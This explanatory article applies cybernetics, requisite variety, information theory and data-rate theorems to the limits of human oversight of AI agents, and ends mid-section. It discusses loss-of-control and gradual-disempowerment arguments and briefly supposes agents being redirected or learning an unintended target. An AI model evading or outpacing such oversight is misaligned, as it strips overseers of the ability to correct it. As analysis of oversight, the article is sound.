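# Human oversight capacity: control-theoretic and requisite-variety models

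## Human supervision described as a feedback loop

Human oversight capacity is the amount of AI activity that a supervisor, whether one person, a review team or a whole institution, can check and correct per unit of time at a stated quality. Models from several fields apply to this quantity, including control engineering, information theory, queueing theory and the economics of attention. They share a framework from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. In this framework, the supervisor is a *regulator*, meaning anything that acts to keep an outcome within acceptable bounds. A *disturbance* is anything that would push the outcome out of bounds if nobody responded. The regulator can take in only so much information and make only so many interventions, and the models are used to work out the consequences of that limit.

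Some of the results are theorems that hold for any regulator, human or machine. Others come from simulations or from experiments on people whose work only loosely resembles overseeing AI. Many of the papers that apply the models to AI are unreviewed preprints from 2026.

### A developer and five agents

In an example with invented figures, a software developer supervises five coding agents. These are programs built on a large language model that read a codebase, edit files and run commands without waiting for a person between steps. Each agent takes an action every twenty seconds, so the developer faces fifteen actions a minute. One agent starts to edit the wrong configuration file while she is reading another agent's changes, and she looks across only after ninety seconds. She needs a minute to work out what happened and ten seconds to decide that it matters and press stop. The agent's current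 command runs for another five seconds before it halts.

The supervisor's correction takes effect 165 seconds after the mistake. By then the faulty agent has taken eight more actions, and the five agents together have taken about forty.

The episode has the parts of any feedback loop. Sensing covers everything the developer can use to learn the state of the work, including the screen, the logs and any alert. Deciding covers both the minute she spent puzzling out the problem and her choice to act. Intervening is the stop command here, but it could also be a rollback or a rewritten instruction. The *response delay* is the time from the event until a correction takes effect. Here it was 165 seconds, most of which she spent noticing and understanding the problem. An immediate alert would save her ninety seconds, compared with a few seconds for a better stop button.

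Supervision is a feedback loop because the supervisor's intervention changes what she observes next. Control engineers write the simplest version as *u*(*t*) = *K*(*r*(*t*) − *y*(*t*)), where *r* is the state she wants, *y* the state she observes, *u* her correction, and *K* a number for how strongly the correction responds to a given gap. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that a system without the return path from *y* to *u* cannot correct itself, and deviations accumulate unless the process is stable on its own. A developer who writes instructions and goes home for the day has cut that path until the morning. In software, the equation is an analogy, because neither *r* nor *y* is a number and the gap between them is a judgement about whether the code does what she meant. The information-theoretic results carry over better because they need only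 states that someone could tell apart.

The preprint *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as a "cybernetic control loop" with much the same parts: overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. For the loop to close, according to the paper, the relevant cue must be available in time, and the overseer must notice it and read it correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that still works at that moment. The developer nearly missed the cue, and a slower supervisor, or one overseeing a faster agent, would have missed it.

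Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four cases (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics) by filling in a template for each. The templates record who is supposed to do what, but not how well anyone oversees. In the hiring case, two people formally held the oversight role and each could plausibly leave the job to the other, so adding a second overseer may not double oversight capacity.

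### Bits, from a coin to an approval

To ask how much can pass round such a loop, one needs a unit, and information theory supplies it. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, and learning how it landed is worth one bit. Learning which of eight equally likely things happened is worth three bits, since three coin tosses have eight possible results. When the outcomes are not equally likely, the average uncertainty is the *entropy*,

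*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

with the sum running over the possible outcomes and *p* the probability of each. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has none, because the toss teaches nobody anything.

Now let an agent submit an action for a yes/no approval, and suppose that one action in twenty is faulty. Whether a given action is faulty is then a heavily biased coin, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. The reviewer's verdict ought to remove some of that uncertainty. *Mutual information* measures how much it removes:

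*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *X* is the true state of the action, *Y* is the verdict, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once the verdict is known.

Three reviewers show why mutual information is a better measure than accuracy. The first approves every action. She is right 95% of the time, but her verdicts carry zero bits of information because they would be the same whatever the agent did. The second tosses a coin for each action. His verdicts have a full bit of entropy, but their mutual information with the truth is also zero. The third correctly judges 90% of sound actions and 90% of faulty ones. Her verdicts carry about 0.12 bits each, which removes about 40% of the uncertainty about whether an action is sound. Two thirds of her rejections are false alarms, because sound actions are much more common than faulty ones. Her accuracy is 90%, so an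 organisation that scored its reviewers on accuracy would rank her below the one who approves everything.

*Channel capacity* is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. It equals the largest mutual information that any mix of inputs would yield. The careful reviewer, who misjudges one in ten sound actions and one in ten faulty ones, has a capacity of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per verdict, or about 16 bits an hour at thirty verdicts an hour. She would reach it only if sound and faulty actions were equally common. Because only one action in twenty is faulty, her verdicts carry about 3.5 bits an hour. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, but not above it. In oversight, the equivalent of coding would be something like second looks and second reviewers,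 which help only to the extent that their errors are independent of the first reviewer's.

The number of bits in a signal, in Shannon's sense, depends on the possibilities it distinguishes, not on what is at stake. A verdict on a typo can therefore carry as many bits as a verdict on deleting a customer database.

A supervisor's corrections can depend on the process only through what reaches her and what she manages to send back. Wang and colleagues express this limit as a lower bound, in which the entropy of the outcome is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the capacity of the regulator's channel. A better decision rule does not remove this limit. The bound assumes that the process will not settle down by itself and that no single action corrects every fault at once. For example, a developer who restores last night's backup can remove many errors with almost no information about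 them, though she also loses the day's work.

### What "capacity" means in each mode of supervision

The developer could have organised her supervision differently, and "capacity" would then have meant something different.

Suppose a reviewer approves every action by five agents before it takes effect. Her capacity is the number of verdicts she can give per hour at a stated error rate. If each verdict takes thirty seconds, she can review two actions a minute, while the agents propose fifteen. Keeping up would take seven and a half reviewers, and with only one, the agents would run at about 13% of their speed. This delay reduces output but not safety, as long as she reads what she approves. If she stops reading and approves everything, the approval record would not show the difference.

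The supervisor in the opening case monitors agents and has the power to stop them. Actions go ahead unless she objects, so verdicts per hour no longer measure her capacity. Her capacity is the number of agents she can watch while still catching a fault before its harm becomes irreversible. That number depends on the task as much as on her. Catching a fault within 165 seconds is soon enough for a bad edit that version control can undo, but far too late for an email to every customer. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are badly suited to long stretches of passive watching, and concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

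She could instead set goals in the morning and review totals in the evening: tests passed, money spent, files changed. In an eight-hour day the five agents take 7,200 actions. If her dashboard has eight equally likely readings, it gives her three bits of information, whether it sums up fifty actions or all 7,200. Her oversight capacity depends partly on how precisely her instructions specify the result she wants, and partly on how much the totals reveal when something has gone wrong. Her corrections affect only the next day's work. But reviewing totals can catch some failures that approving individual actions would miss. In Gaube and colleagues' example, no single decision shows whether a system treats groups of people fairly. The totals need to track the *essential variables*, the few outcomes that must stay within bounds, rather than everything the agents do.

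Gaube and colleagues use slightly different categories. Their "real-time" oversight includes both approval and monitoring, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In "systemic" oversight, a designer watches for drift across many patients and retrains the model. In "compliance" oversight, a hospital officer can order that retraining. One person may fill several of these roles, and each role hands cases to the others. Most real arrangements mix the modes, so a single figure for "oversight capacity" means little unless the mode is specified.

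### Where the idea comes from

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, named the field in *Cybernetics* (1948), from the Greek for steersman, and made feedback its central idea. Shannon published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* the same year. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, drew on both in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook mainly for physiologists, psychologists and social scientists. It contains the law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances call for. *Variety* here means the number of distinguishable states or actions, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, then applied the law to companies, beginning with *Cybernetics and Management* (1959). He argued that a manager faces far more variety than any one person can match,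 so to function, an organisation has to filter what reaches her and amplify what she sends down.

Recent work applies the feedback loop to AI in two easily confused ways. Wang and colleagues treat the language model as the regulator and its task environment as the source of disturbances; the human's main role is to be consulted when the agent's goal needs revising. In oversight models, the human is the regulator, and the AI system is part of what they have to regulate.

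Alignment researchers have used Ashby's law to ask whether human thinking can keep pace in that second role. One speculative thought experiment makes assumptions that favor the humans, supposing an advanced AI system that reports truthfully, spots every potential problem, and asks people for a decision whenever it is unsure. As the system grows, its questions become more varied. In the worst outcome, they become too varied for people to handle, and people lose control even though the system was trying to leave them in charge. People might instead enhance their own cognition and keep up. With luck, the number of decisions that truly need a human might also stay roughly constant. Or a finite amount of instruction might be enough, after which nobody needs to monitor anything. That instruction could be short if the system's concepts resemble human ones, but otherwise it could be as long as something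 like a full description of a human brain.

The four outcomes omit a fifth, in which other machines do part of the checking. That would raise the supervisor's effective capacity, but she would also have to supervise the checkers. The thought experiment still shows that a shortage of human decisions is a problem even when the AI system is honest. Most discussion of AI risk does not separate this problem from deception and power-seeking.

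### What is at stake

If human capacity for supervision is limited and AI activity is not, people may lose influence without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. For over a century, around 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour. If AI systems replace that labour, people will have to rely on deliberate steering alone. Close oversight of AI labour is one form of steering, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it can work, because the labour will probably be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee".

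Kulveit and colleagues also claim that firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that cede control. This claim needs different evidence from their claim about speed and scale. Models of oversight capacity can test the claim about speed and scale, for which Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier piece by Paul Christiano but no measurements. These models can also estimate what strict oversight would cost a firm, but they can't show whether competition will penalize firms that maintain it.

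*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind, including Kulveit and colleagues', assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters less for oversight capacity than it might seem, because a shortfall begins as soon as AI activity passes the ceiling, even if it then stops growing. Five agents were enough to overwhelm the developer who wanted to approve everything. The objection is stronger against the claim that the loss would be permanent, since a pause in AI progress would give supervisors time to improve their tools.

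Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to monitor the system's operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. These abilities correspond to the sensing, deciding and intervening steps of a feedback loop.

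The duty does not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, according to the amended timetable reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) specifies that this date covers listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and that the requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts start on 2 August 2028. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, systems already in service by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The developer's coding agents would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk list.

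Article 14 makes oversight measures proportionate to a system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't specify how many outputs one overseer may face in an hour or how quickly she must be able to respond. It does require that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of this bias. Workload is surely part of the context. An overseer with a clear display, good training and a working stop button would have most of what Article 14 lists, but if she had to judge fifteen decisions a minute, whether she could oversee the system "effectively" would depend on her capacity.

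## The law of requisite variety and what it proves

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how much a regulator can correct, and several 2026 preprints on AI oversight build on it. The proof requires only counting, but it is hard to decide what to count when the regulator is a person supervising machines.

### Ashby's game

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby presents the law as a two-player game. Player D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column. The letter where they meet is the outcome, and R wants it to be one particular letter. No letter may appear twice in the same column, so if R always picks the same column, every change in D's move changes the outcome.

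Suppose the developer with the coding agents faces six possible faults and has three responses. Each letter stands for a state the code can end up in, and she wants *a*.

| Fault | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |
| 4 | d | e | f |
| 5 | e | f | d |
| 6 | f | d | e |

If she always gives response α, the six faults lead to six different end states. If she matches her response to the fault, she can turn faults 1, 2 and 3 into *a* and faults 4, 5 and 6 into *d*. No strategy leaves fewer than two end states. Each column contains *a* only once, so the three responses can turn at most three faults into *a*, and the other faults must end in a different state. In any table of this type with *r* rows and *c* columns, one outcome can likewise cover at most *c* rows, so at least *r*/*c* different outcomes remain.

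In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction. With *V* for variety in bits, and O for the outcome,

*V*(O) ≥ *V*(D) − *V*(R).

Six faults have 2.58 bits of variety and three responses have 1.58 bits, so the outcomes must have at least one bit, or two distinct outcomes. Ashby summarized the law by saying that only "variety can destroy variety".

A supervisor can usually accept more than one end state. If *g* of the letters are acceptable, her *c* responses can bring at most *c* × *g* faults to an acceptable end state, so she can handle all *r* faults only if *c* × *g* ≥ *r*. Three responses are enough for all six faults when both *a* and *d* are acceptable, but she needs at least six when only *a* is.

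Meeting this condition does not guarantee success. Ashby illustrates the law with a table of nine disturbances and three responses, for which the law sets a minimum of three distinct outcomes. In that particular table, however, R can only reduce the number to five. In one row, all three responses lead to the same outcome, so R's choice makes no difference there. Similarly, an overseer can have many controls, none of which helps with the fault she faces.

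Ashby insists that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It describes which arrangements of letters in a rectangular table are possible, so no invention could overturn it. For the same reason, it contains no facts about any actual overseer. Someone adds those facts when filling in the table, by deciding which disturbances to list, which outcomes to treat as different and which responses the overseer has. Anyone who claims that human oversight of AI must fail is therefore making a claim about those entries.

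### Responses that work without looking

Real tables often break Ashby's condition. A developer who restores last night's backup ends up with the same code whatever the fault was, so that response is a column with one letter all the way down. Ashby extends the law to cover such cases. If each letter can appear *k* times in a column, then

*V*(O) ≥ *V*(D) − log *k* − *V*(R).

If each of the developer's three responses repaired faults in pairs, *k* would be 2 and the floor would fall from one bit to zero. Ashby compares this kind of defence to a tortoise's shell, which stops most blows without the tortoise knowing anything about them. He contrasts it with a fencer without armour, who has to watch his opponent closely and answer each thrust with the right parry.

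An approval gate works somewhat like a shell, because refusing an action leaves the system as it was, whatever the action would have done. A reviewer can prevent all harm from the agents' actions by refusing everything unread, so the law sets no minimum level of harm at a gate. It sets one only when the outcome also includes useful work, because refusing a sound action then has a different result from refusing a faulty one. A reviewer with too little variety can stay safe by refusing what she has not understood, but useful work is lost as a result.

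Someone who monitors agents that act without waiting has no such default, and she also can't count on seeing the disturbance and responding before the outcome is settled, as R does in the game. Ashby calls a regulator *error-controlled* if it detects the disturbance only through the outcome, as a thermostat detects a cold flask only when the water cools. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because if it held the outcome exactly constant, the outcome would carry no information about the disturbance for it to react to. But most outcomes vary by degree, so small errors can supply the information needed to prevent large ones, as when a developer learns of faults from failing tests. This does not help her when the first visible error is irreversible, such as an email already sent to every customer.

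### The same law in entropies

Counting treats a fault that happens daily and a fault that happens once a decade alike. Ashby therefore proves the law again for entropies, in Shannon's terms, with D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the essential variables. He replaces the rule about repeated letters with the assumption that, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

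*H*(E|R) ≥ *H*(D|R).

The rest is bookkeeping. The joint entropy of D and R can be written in two ways:

*H*(D) + *H*(R|D) = *H*(R) + *H*(D|R).

By the assumption, the right-hand side is at most *H*(R) + *H*(E|R), which is the joint entropy of R and E. That in turn is at most *H*(R) + *H*(E). Rearranging gives

*H*(E) ≥ *H*(D) − [*H*(R) − *H*(R|D)].

The bracket is the mutual information *I*(D;R), so a regulator can lower the entropy of the outcome by at most the number of bits that her responses carry about the disturbance. If R always responds the same way to a given disturbance, *H*(R|D) is zero and the bracket is just *H*(R). The reviewer who judges by tossing a coin does not lower the floor, because her responses carry no information about the disturbance. Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel, a limit that Wang and colleagues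 restate for AI agents.

The entropy form has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. Because it is an average, it can make a dangerous situation look easy. If one of sixteen faults accounts for 85% of cases and the others for 1% each, their entropy is only 1.2 bits, against 4 bits if all were equally likely, and a regulator with two responses faces an entropy floor of about 0.2 bits. Yet under the rule about repeated letters, two responses still leave at least eight different outcomes, and one of the rare ones may be a catastrophe. Entropy also measures only how predictable the outcome is, so an agent that deletes the customer database every night has an outcome entropy of zero.

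### What feedback adds to blind control

How much of a regulator's success comes from watching, and how much would she have achieved with her eyes shut? The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd answered this with a theorem that they published in 2000 and developed further in 2004. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, C the action and X′ the state afterwards. Control is *open-loop* when the controller chooses C without any information about X, and *closed-loop* when C can depend on X. The reduction in entropy is Δ*H* = *H*(X) − *H*(X′), and the theorem is

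Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open, max) + *I*(X;C),

where Δ*H*(open, max) is the largest reduction that open-loop control could achieve from any starting distribution.

The proof starts with the cases in which the controller chooses a particular action *c*. The action is constant across these cases, as in open-loop control, so it reduces entropy by at most Δ*H*(open, max). Averaging over all actions gives *H*(X′|C) ≥ *H*(X|C) − Δ*H*(open, max). Since *H*(X′) is at least *H*(X′|C), and *H*(X|C) equals *H*(X) − *I*(X;C), the theorem follows by substitution.

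For example, a configuration file has three on/off settings, each independently on or off with equal probability, so its entropy is three bits. Every command available to the developer switches the first setting off, and some also flip the second, but none affects the third. Without observing the file (open-loop control), she can remove one bit of entropy. If a log line shows whether the second setting is on, she can choose whether to flip it and so remove another bit. The total of two bits equals the bound, which is the one bit she can remove by open-loop control plus the one bit of information in the log line. If she had a command that restored the whole file, open-loop control would remove all three bits, and the log line would not help her remove more.

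The theorem has the same form as Ashby's extended law, which in entropy terms is *H*(E) ≥ *H*(D) − *K* − *I*(D;R). *K* is the uncertainty that disappears even when R does not vary her response, and Touchette and Lloyd in effect give an upper limit on it. For an overseer, *K* covers safeguards that work without her attention, such as backups, spending caps and automatic rollback, and her attention has to supply the rest of the reduction in uncertainty.

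### Whether an overseer must have a model

In a better-known result, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim to show that building models is necessary rather than optional. Their setup has a system with events S, a regulator with events R, and a rule that assigns an outcome Z to each pair of events. A regulator is described by the probability that it makes each response given each system event. It is optimal if no other regulator gives the outcome a lower entropy.

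Conant and Ashby first show that an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome for a given system event. Suppose that, for some event, its responses sometimes lead to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes to *z*₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and keeping only one of them makes the regulator simpler without changing the outcomes. The result is a rule that assigns one response to each system event, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

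The theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though these are more complicated than they need to be. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on an internet forum, calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the "most misleading" its author has seen in mathematics. One objection is that the proof lets the regulator respond to the true state of the system, which in practice it would have to infer. Another is that a regulator that only copies its input would count as a model. The developer's habit of restoring the backup whatever has happened would also count, since a rule that assigns the same response to every event is still a rule. The proof does not address what happens inside the regulator.

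The post repairs the theorem by adding conditions. The regulator receives some information early and more later, and the later information determines which of many possible problems it has to solve. If these problems are varied enough, a regulator that performs optimally while storing as little as possible between the two must store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given the early information, which can fairly be called a model. A supervisor who reads an agent's logs in the morning and must answer unforeseen questions about them in the afternoon is in roughly this position, except that people neither perform optimally nor remember only what they need.

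Some writers on AI oversight infer more from the 1970 theorem than it proves. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a preprint on governing AI agents in companies, infers that an oversight system must contain a model of its agents. It recommends that supervisors work from structured summaries of what an agent intended and how far it has strayed, rather than from raw logs. This may well be good design, but the theorem doesn't show it. A supervisor who follows the rule "stop any agent that touches the payments database" has a mapping from events to responses and needs no idea of what the agents are doing. Touchette and Lloyd's bound supports a weaker claim. If a supervisor removes more bits of uncertainty about the system's state than blind control can, she must have at least as many bits of information about that state as the difference, in whatever form.

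### Which variety the overseer has to match

Two of Ashby's exercises show what belongs on the disturbance side of the inequality. In one, an insect's optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying twenty bits a second, and the insect must defend itself against ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. The dangers amount to at most ten bits a second, well within the nerve's capacity of 2,000. The insect's surroundings vary in far more ways, but the exercise counts only the dangers. In the other exercise, a source of noise produces five bits a second, but only two would reach the outcome if the regulator did nothing. The channel that tells the regulator about the noise therefore needs to carry only two bits a second.

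In another exercise, which has the opposite result, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. His ten signallers together send him 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the enemy's ten million, so he cannot regulate completely. But if most of those manoeuvres don't affect the battle, he may have enough information.

The same applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent picks each action from 1,024 equally likely ones, so its behaviour has ten bits of entropy per action. Sixteen of the actions are harmful, each in a different way that needs its own remedy. The overseer then needs seventeen responses, the sixteen remedies plus leaving the agent alone. The entropy of the disturbance, meaning which harm if any has occurred, is about 0.18 bits per action. If one stop button deals with all sixteen harms, the overseer needs only two responses, although the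 entropy of the agent's behaviour is unchanged.

Telukunta and colleagues count behaviour. They write H(A) for the entropy of what the agents do and H(O) for the variety of the oversight system, and they require that

*H*(O) ≥ *H*(A) − *H*(A|O).

They argue that agents' variety grows combinatorially with the agents' number, tools and autonomy, while a human's is fixed, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". The inequality can't support this conclusion because every overseer satisfies it, however bad. Its right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed the entropy of O. A reviewer who approves everything satisfies it, with zero on both sides, and so does one who decides by tossing a coin.

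A condition that an overseer can fail comes from Ashby's extended law. If *h* is the most uncertainty she can accept in the essential variables, she needs

*I*(D;R) ≥ *H*(D) − *K* − *h*.

In the opening section's invented example, the reviewer's shortfall depends heavily on the choice of D. Five agents take 900 actions an hour. If D is everything the agents do, at ten bits an action, its entropy is 9,000 bits an hour. If D is only whether each action is faulty, and one in twenty is, its entropy is about 260 bits an hour. The careful reviewer's verdicts supply 3.5 bits an hour. She falls far short under either choice if the agents do not wait for her, nothing else catches their faults, and every fault matters. But under the second choice the gap is about seventy-fold rather than 2,600-fold, and most of it comes from the agents' pace, which she could change. If automatic checks had already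 caught nearly all the faults, there might be no gap at all, so whether unaided oversight fails has to be measured.

Telukunta and colleagues propose another inequality that an organisation could fail: human variety, multiplied by a gain *G* from tools such as automated triage, must at least equal the agents' peak variety. They would block deployment wherever it does not hold. Anyone applying the test must first settle its units. If the human can manage ten bits and the agents produce thirty, the required gain is 3 when variety is measured in bits. It is about a million when variety is a number of states, because twenty extra bits multiply the number of states by 2²⁰. How far layers of tools and staff can amplify one person is a separate question. The preprint's empirical studies classify documented failures, software tools and public deployments, but they do not measure either side of the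 inequality.

Wang and colleagues make a similar mistake in stating the law itself. They say that complete control of an environment requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the environment, counting every state that anyone could distinguish. Ashby's insect could not survive in a meadow under that requirement. Ashby's fencer blocks information only from the variables on which his life depends, and the law limits only what reaches those variables.

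Choosing the right D does not make oversight easy. To send the one bit that marks an action as harmful, a supervisor may have to read all of it, along with hundreds of harmless ones. The law covers the information in her judgement but not the labour needed to reach it. It also assumes that R can see D's move. If an agent's faults look exactly like its sound work, her responses cannot carry any information about them, so giving her more possible responses will not help.

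### What an overseer can do and what she will do

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues' preprint *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes a system's *intrinsic variety*, what it can do, from its *effective variety*, what it will do in operation. In their view, Ashby's law applies to effective variety. In their example, a heating system has enough power for a blizzard, but someone has configured it never to run at full power, so the house gets cold. Speed is also part of variety, since a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year would fail with any boiler.

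Most of the ways human oversight can fail involve effective variety falling below intrinsic variety. A reviewer with an "approve" and a "reject" button has one bit of intrinsic variety. If she always approves, because rejections cause trouble with her manager or because she has stopped reading, her effective variety is zero. A stop button that nobody has the authority to press also provides zero effective variety. A design requirement can specify roughly which controls an overseer has on her screen, but a list of those controls measures only her intrinsic variety. The entropy form measures effective variety, because *I*(D;R) depends on the responses she actually makes.

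It is harder to decide how to count the agents' variety. An agent that could delete a database but in practice never does has a small effective variety. A supervisor who counts only that will find her job manageable, but she is trusting the agent to keep behaving as it has. If an attacker could redirect the agent, or an update could change its behavior, it is safer to count everything its permissions allow. Chin and colleagues add that the full variety of an environment may be unknown in advance. In Ashby's terms, the table may have rows that its author has not thought of, and an overseer has no prepared response to those.

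They also describe a trade-off in which rules that keep the parts of an organisation in line with its goals usually reduce what those parts can do. If a delivery company gives its drivers no discretion, they will be easier to direct but worse at coping with a closed road. Strict rules for reviewers similarly make verdicts consistent but remove responses that an unusual case might need.

### A weak supervisor and a stronger model

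Since 2023, researchers have trained strong AI models on labels produced by weaker ones, and the strong model can become more accurate than the weaker one. This appears to violate Ashby's law, because a regulator with less variety seems to have controlled a system with more.

In the preprint *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, Li and Lu (2026) reply that the weak supervisor is "teaching" rather than "guarding". Its labels adjust the strong model during training, and it does not have to recognise and respond to everything the strong model might do. A guard does, so they require its variety to cover the behaviour that the system actually exhibits. They measure the variety of that behaviour as log₂(1 + *MS*) bits, where *M* is the size of the task space and *S* is a capability score between 0 and 1. With *M* at 1,023, a system at full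 capability exhibits ten bits and one at half capability about nine. Li and Lu concede that data could refute this formula. The formula also counts harmless behaviour, so it overstates what a guard has to match.

Their distinction holds up, and Ashby's book contains a way to express it. Besides D and R, Ashby describes a controller, C, who tells R which outcome to aim for. If R is a perfect regulator, C has complete control over the outcome without knowing the disturbances, and C's messages only have to specify the target. In the training experiments, the weak supervisor corresponds to C and the strong model to R. A thousand yes/no labels that are right 80% of the time, with independent errors, carry at most about 280 bits. In principle, that is enough to pick out one target from an enormous number, provided that the strong model can already pursue it.

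So the experiments do not contradict the law. They do suggest that a supervisor who can supply only a few bits may gain more control by setting the target than by checking each action. But C's control is only as good as R. If the strong model has learned a slightly different target from the one its teacher meant, someone has to notice. If the supervisor cannot tell the two targets apart in the cases where they differ, the supervisor's responses carry no information about the difference.

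## How much information it takes to steer an unstable process

Ashby's law treats each fault as a single move in a game, but many faults get worse if uncorrected. An agent that misreads a figure may base its next decision on the mistake, and the decision after that on both. Control engineers call a process *unstable* if a small deviation grows by itself. The data-rate theorem gives how many bits per unit of time a regulator needs to keep such a process within bounds.

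### One deviation that doubles every hour

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent keeps a warehouse stocked. It forecasts demand partly from its own past orders, so any gap between the stock and the target doubles every hour. Unforeseen sales and returns also move the gap by up to five units either way. A supervisor can order any correction, but she learns about the gap only from a short hourly message.

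Before the message, she knows only that the gap lies somewhere in a range *L* units wide. If the message can take *M* different values, the best it can do is tell her which of *M* equal parts of that range contains the gap. She then orders the correction that would bring the middle of that part to zero. This leaves a range of *L*/*M*, which doubles over the next hour, while the unforeseen changes add ten units:

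*L*(next) = 2*L*/*M* + 10.

With two possible messages, the range widens by ten units every hour indefinitely. With three it settles at 30 units, with four at 20, and with sixteen at about 11. Two messages can carry one bit, so she needs slightly more than one bit an hour to keep the gap bounded, and additional bits narrow the range. The range can never settle below ten units, because each hour's sales and returns happen after the message.

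Less information is needed when the deviation grows more slowly. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example in which the deviation multiplies by 1.5 at each step and a disturbance adds or subtracts at most half a unit. An observer reports only whether the deviation is positive, and the controller then shifts it by 1.5 units in the opposite direction. Without the shift, a deviation between 0 and 2 would end up between −0.5 and 3.5. The shift brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same holds for negative deviations, so one bit per step keeps the deviation in that range forever. The theoretical minimum is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits per step.

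A process that can drift in several independent ways has a growth factor for each of them (in matrix terms, its eigenvalues). The range then becomes a region with a volume. At each step the volume multiplies by the product of the growth factors, and a message with *M* values can divide it by at most *M*. Deviations with a factor below one shrink by themselves and need no messages. The required rate *R*, in bits per step, is therefore

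*R* > Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the sum runs over every growth factor λᵢ whose size exceeds one. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved a general version for channels that make no errors. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, proved one for systems with random disturbances. The limit applies to every possible way of encoding the messages and choosing the corrections.

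Fewer bits can be enough when the disturbance follows a known pattern. Sahai and Mitter mention a process that quadruples at each step, which would normally need two bits. Its disturbance is always either +1 or −1, so one bit is enough to tell the controller which occurred.

### A million deviations

A single deviation that doubles every hour needs one bit an hour, which any person can supply. A million independent deviations of the same kind need a million bits an hour, or about 278 bits per second, which is more than any person can supply. At about ten bits per second, a common estimate of the human rate, a supervisor could cover 36,000 of them if she did nothing else and never took a break.

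None of the million deviations is hard to control by itself. The supervisor runs out of bandwidth because so many things need separate correction. Ten times as many deviations need ten times the rate, whereas a deviation that grows tenfold in an hour needs only 3.3 times the rate of one that doubles. A single deviation would need 278 bits per second only if it doubled every 3.6 milliseconds, and the supervisor would then respond too slowly to control it even with enough bandwidth. Slowing all the deviations at once greatly reduces the rate they need. If each of the million grew by 1% an hour, together they would need about four bits per second.

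The figure of 278 depends on the deviations being independent. Suppose instead that all million warehouses use one demand forecast, and each warehouse's gap grows only because the error in the forecast grows. The whole system then has one unstable growth factor and needs one bit an hour, because correcting the forecast corrects every warehouse. This works only if the supervisor can correct the forecast itself.

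Deviations that look alike still each add to the requirement. Part II of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* counts a growth factor as many times as it occurs and proves that each occurrence needs its own reliable stream of messages. A million agents running identical software, each compounding its own mistakes, need a million streams. If the supervisor sent them all the same correction, it would bring some warehouses closer to target and push others further away. Copies of one AI model probably need more than one stream but fewer than one per copy, because they share flaws but work on different inputs.

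### Messages that go missing

The theorem assumes that every message arrives intact. Sahai and Mitter show by example that, for a channel that makes errors, replacing *R* with Shannon's channel capacity is not enough to guarantee control. Their process again grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. Half the time, the controller receives the exact size of the deviation and resets it; otherwise, it receives nothing. The channel's capacity is infinite because an exact number can carry unlimited bits.

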